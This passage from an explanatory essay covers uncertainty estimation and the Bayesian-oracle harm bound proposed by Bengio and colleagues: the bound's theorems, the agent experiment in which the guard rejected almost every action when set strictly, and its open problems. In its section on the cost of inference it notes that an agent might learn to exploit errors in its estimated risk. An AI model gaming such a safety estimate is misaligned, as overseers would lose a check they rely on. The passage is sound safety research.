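Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a comparison of many methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. The two concepts could still be distinct, because a strange image may have high uncertainty of both kinds. But with correlations this high, the two estimates rank inputs in nearly the same order, so reporting both adds little.

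Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not hold for chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, there is no single answer until the user names a country. The uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once and reducible if it can ask which country the user means. This counts against a fixed division into two kinds, but it fits the view that reducibility depends on what data the learner can collect. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms are still useful, for example in choosing training data, as long as researchers define them.

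### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou and colleagues (2023) estimate epistemic uncertainty without using the spread of samples. According to Jiménez and colleagues, the method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, defines this uncertainty as excess risk, the gap between a predictor's expected loss at an input and the loss of the best possible predictor there. A second model learns to predict this gap from the first model's errors on data outside its training set.

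An error predictor can reveal errors that all the samples share. For the straight line fitted to 10,000 points from a curve, an accurate one would predict an excess error of 1 at x = 1, where the predictive variance is 0.0003.

But this method requires an estimate of how much of the error is noise. Repeated measurements at the same input could provide one, and in some problems there is no noise to subtract. If the estimate comes from the network itself, it may already include the network's error, and subtracting it would then hide the error beyond the noise. The second model also has to be trained on errors at relevant inputs. In the two-feature model where x₂ is always zero, the held-out errors contain no information about x₂ = 3, whereas the posterior with a wide prior at least has a large predictive variance there. Jiménez and colleagues also note the extra work of training and maintaining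 a second model.

### Equal variance, different dangers

Suppose 1% of the posterior assigns a probability of 100% to an action causing harm, and the other 99% assigns a probability of zero. The standard deviation of the probability of harm is about 0.1. It is also 0.1 if half of the posterior assigns a probability of 40% and the other half 60%. The average probability is 1% in the first case and 50% in the second, so someone who looked only at the variance would miss the most important difference.

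Reporting the average as well doesn't solve the problem. The last two beliefs in this table have the same average and the same standard deviation, but only one includes a hypothesis under which harm is certain.

| Belief about the probability of harm | Average | Standard deviation | Mutual information (bits) | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% say 1, 99% say 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 1 |
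| Half say 0.4, half say 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.6 |
| Half say 0, half say 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.108 | 0.2 |
| 1.2% say 1, 98.8% say 0.089 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.042 | 1 |

Mutual information doesn't measure the danger either. It is higher for the third belief than for the fourth, even though the probability of harm is at most 20% in the third.

Someone who has to act immediately and wants to minimise expected harm needs only the average across the samples. The spread matters if they have time to investigate first, or if they want a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true. For a guarantee, the highest value among the plausible hypotheses is more useful than the variance.

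### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio proposed such a rule in February 2024. An AI should reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that the action would cause major harm. More precisely, it should reject the action if some hypothesis's posterior probability, multiplied by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, exceeds a threshold. For the first belief in the table, the largest product is 0.01, so a threshold of 0.001 would block the action and a threshold of 0.05 would allow it.

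Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned the idea into theorems. Their posterior is over theories of the world, not over weights. A theory is a probability distribution over observations, together with a probability of harm for each action. The simplest theorem makes four assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from the true theory, τ*.
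- The set of theories is finite or countable and includes τ*.
- The prior gives τ* a probability above zero.
- No two theories predict the same distribution of observations.

Under these assumptions the posterior probability of τ* goes to 1, so after some number of observations τ* becomes, and remains, the most probable theory. Let h(τ) be the probability of harm under theory τ, and let τ̃ be the cautious theory, the one with the largest product P(τ | D)h(τ). Then

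P(τ* | D)h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D)h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D)h(τ*)

The left inequality holds because τ* is the most probable theory, and the right one holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the risk under the cautious theory is never lower than the true risk.

For the belief with 99% on "impossible" and 1% on "certain", the products are 0 and 0.01, so the cautious theory is the one that predicts certain harm, and the bound is 1. For the belief split between 40% and 60%, the products are 0.2 and 0.3, and the bound is 0.6. The two beliefs have the same variance, but the rule gives the higher bound to the one with the much lower average risk. This is a consequence of requiring a guarantee. If the leading theory gives harm a probability of exactly zero, a rival theory with a probability of one in a billion can still set the bound.

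The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of τ* over a rival by the KL divergence between them. If τ* assigns an event a probability of 50% and a rival assigns it 51%, the divergence is 0.0002. If the prior favours the rival by 1,000 to 1, it takes about 35,000 observations to make the odds even.

The theorem also does not transfer directly to weight samples. Weights vary continuously, so each exact setting has a posterior probability of zero. If we used the probability density instead, the choice of cautious network would depend on how the modeller scaled the weights. Storing weights with limited precision makes the possible settings countable, but swapping neurons can produce a different setting that gives the same function, and the theorem does not allow such duplicates. We would first have to merge all the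 settings that give the same function.

### When observations are not independent

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that one divided by the posterior probability of the truth does not increase on average. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below δ times its prior probability.

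The agent then ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true theory at every step, and the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true probability of harm. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.0005.

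They tested both rules in a game with ten possible actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. One of 1,024 hidden settings determined the average rewards, and a reward above a certain level blew up the machine and ended the game. A guarantee at the 95% level would require α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the agent rarely caused an explosion, but it rejected almost every action and earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and often caused an explosion. At intermediate values, the results were similar to those of a simpler rule that used the average probability of harm. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions did not hold here, was also very conservative.

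So in this test the cautious rules had no clear advantage over the average unless safety was worth giving up most of the reward. The test was also favourable in one respect, because the true theory was always among the 1,024.

### What if the true theory is missing?

An undated online draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that this last condition is the weak point. Nobody can check that the set of theories includes an adequate model of the world without already knowing what an adequate model is. According to the draft, the bound guarantees nothing if the condition fails.

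Bengio and colleagues partly anticipated this, noting that when the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. But this preserves only the convergence result, not the bound on harm. A theory can be the closest to the truth because it predicts everyday observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. And if two wrong theories are equally close, the posterior may swing between them forever, as with the fair coin and two biased hypotheses.

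Bengio's answer is to make the set of hypotheses enormous. Hypotheses could be computer programs of any length, with a prior probability of about 2^(−L) for a program of L bits. The set would contain every explanation a human could conceive. Bengio argues that if the system also reads the scientific literature, it should miss only those plausible theories that humans miss too.

This weakens the objection but makes excessive caution more likely. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior probability is about 10^(−301). For a 95% guarantee with dependent data, α would have to be below 10^(−302), and the set would include theories that nobody would call plausible, some of which would predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem. They also suggest that bounds based on partial theories, like the stories people tell about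 what could go wrong, might remove the need for a single theory that describes everything correctly.

### The cost of inference

Exact inference over so many theories is infeasible, and ordinary sampling needs about 300 draws to reliably find a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1%. Bengio proposes sampling hypotheses from the posterior conditional on harm occurring. In the example where a hypothesis with 1% probability predicts certain harm and the remaining 99% predicts none, conditioning on harm rules out everything except the dangerous hypothesis, so every sample finds it. An ordinary ensemble has no such way to search for disagreement about harm.

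To make this practical, Bengio would use amortized inference, which means training a neural network in advance to estimate the required probabilities quickly for each query. The estimates could improve with a larger network and longer training, without new observations. Bengio and colleagues cite earlier work on causal structures and language models as evidence that this is feasible. But they say that finding the set of theories for dependent data is much harder than estimating the posterior, and that an agent might learn to exploit errors in the estimated risk.

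Missing a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm is more dangerous than treating an implausible one as plausible, which may only make the system too cautious. If the network misses such a hypothesis, the system may be confidently wrong, and samples from the same network are unlikely to reveal the omission. Bengio suggests searching with a second, more exploratory generator of hypotheses, and continuing to train when a decision is difficult. These measures would make omissions less likely, but they don't bound how many remain.
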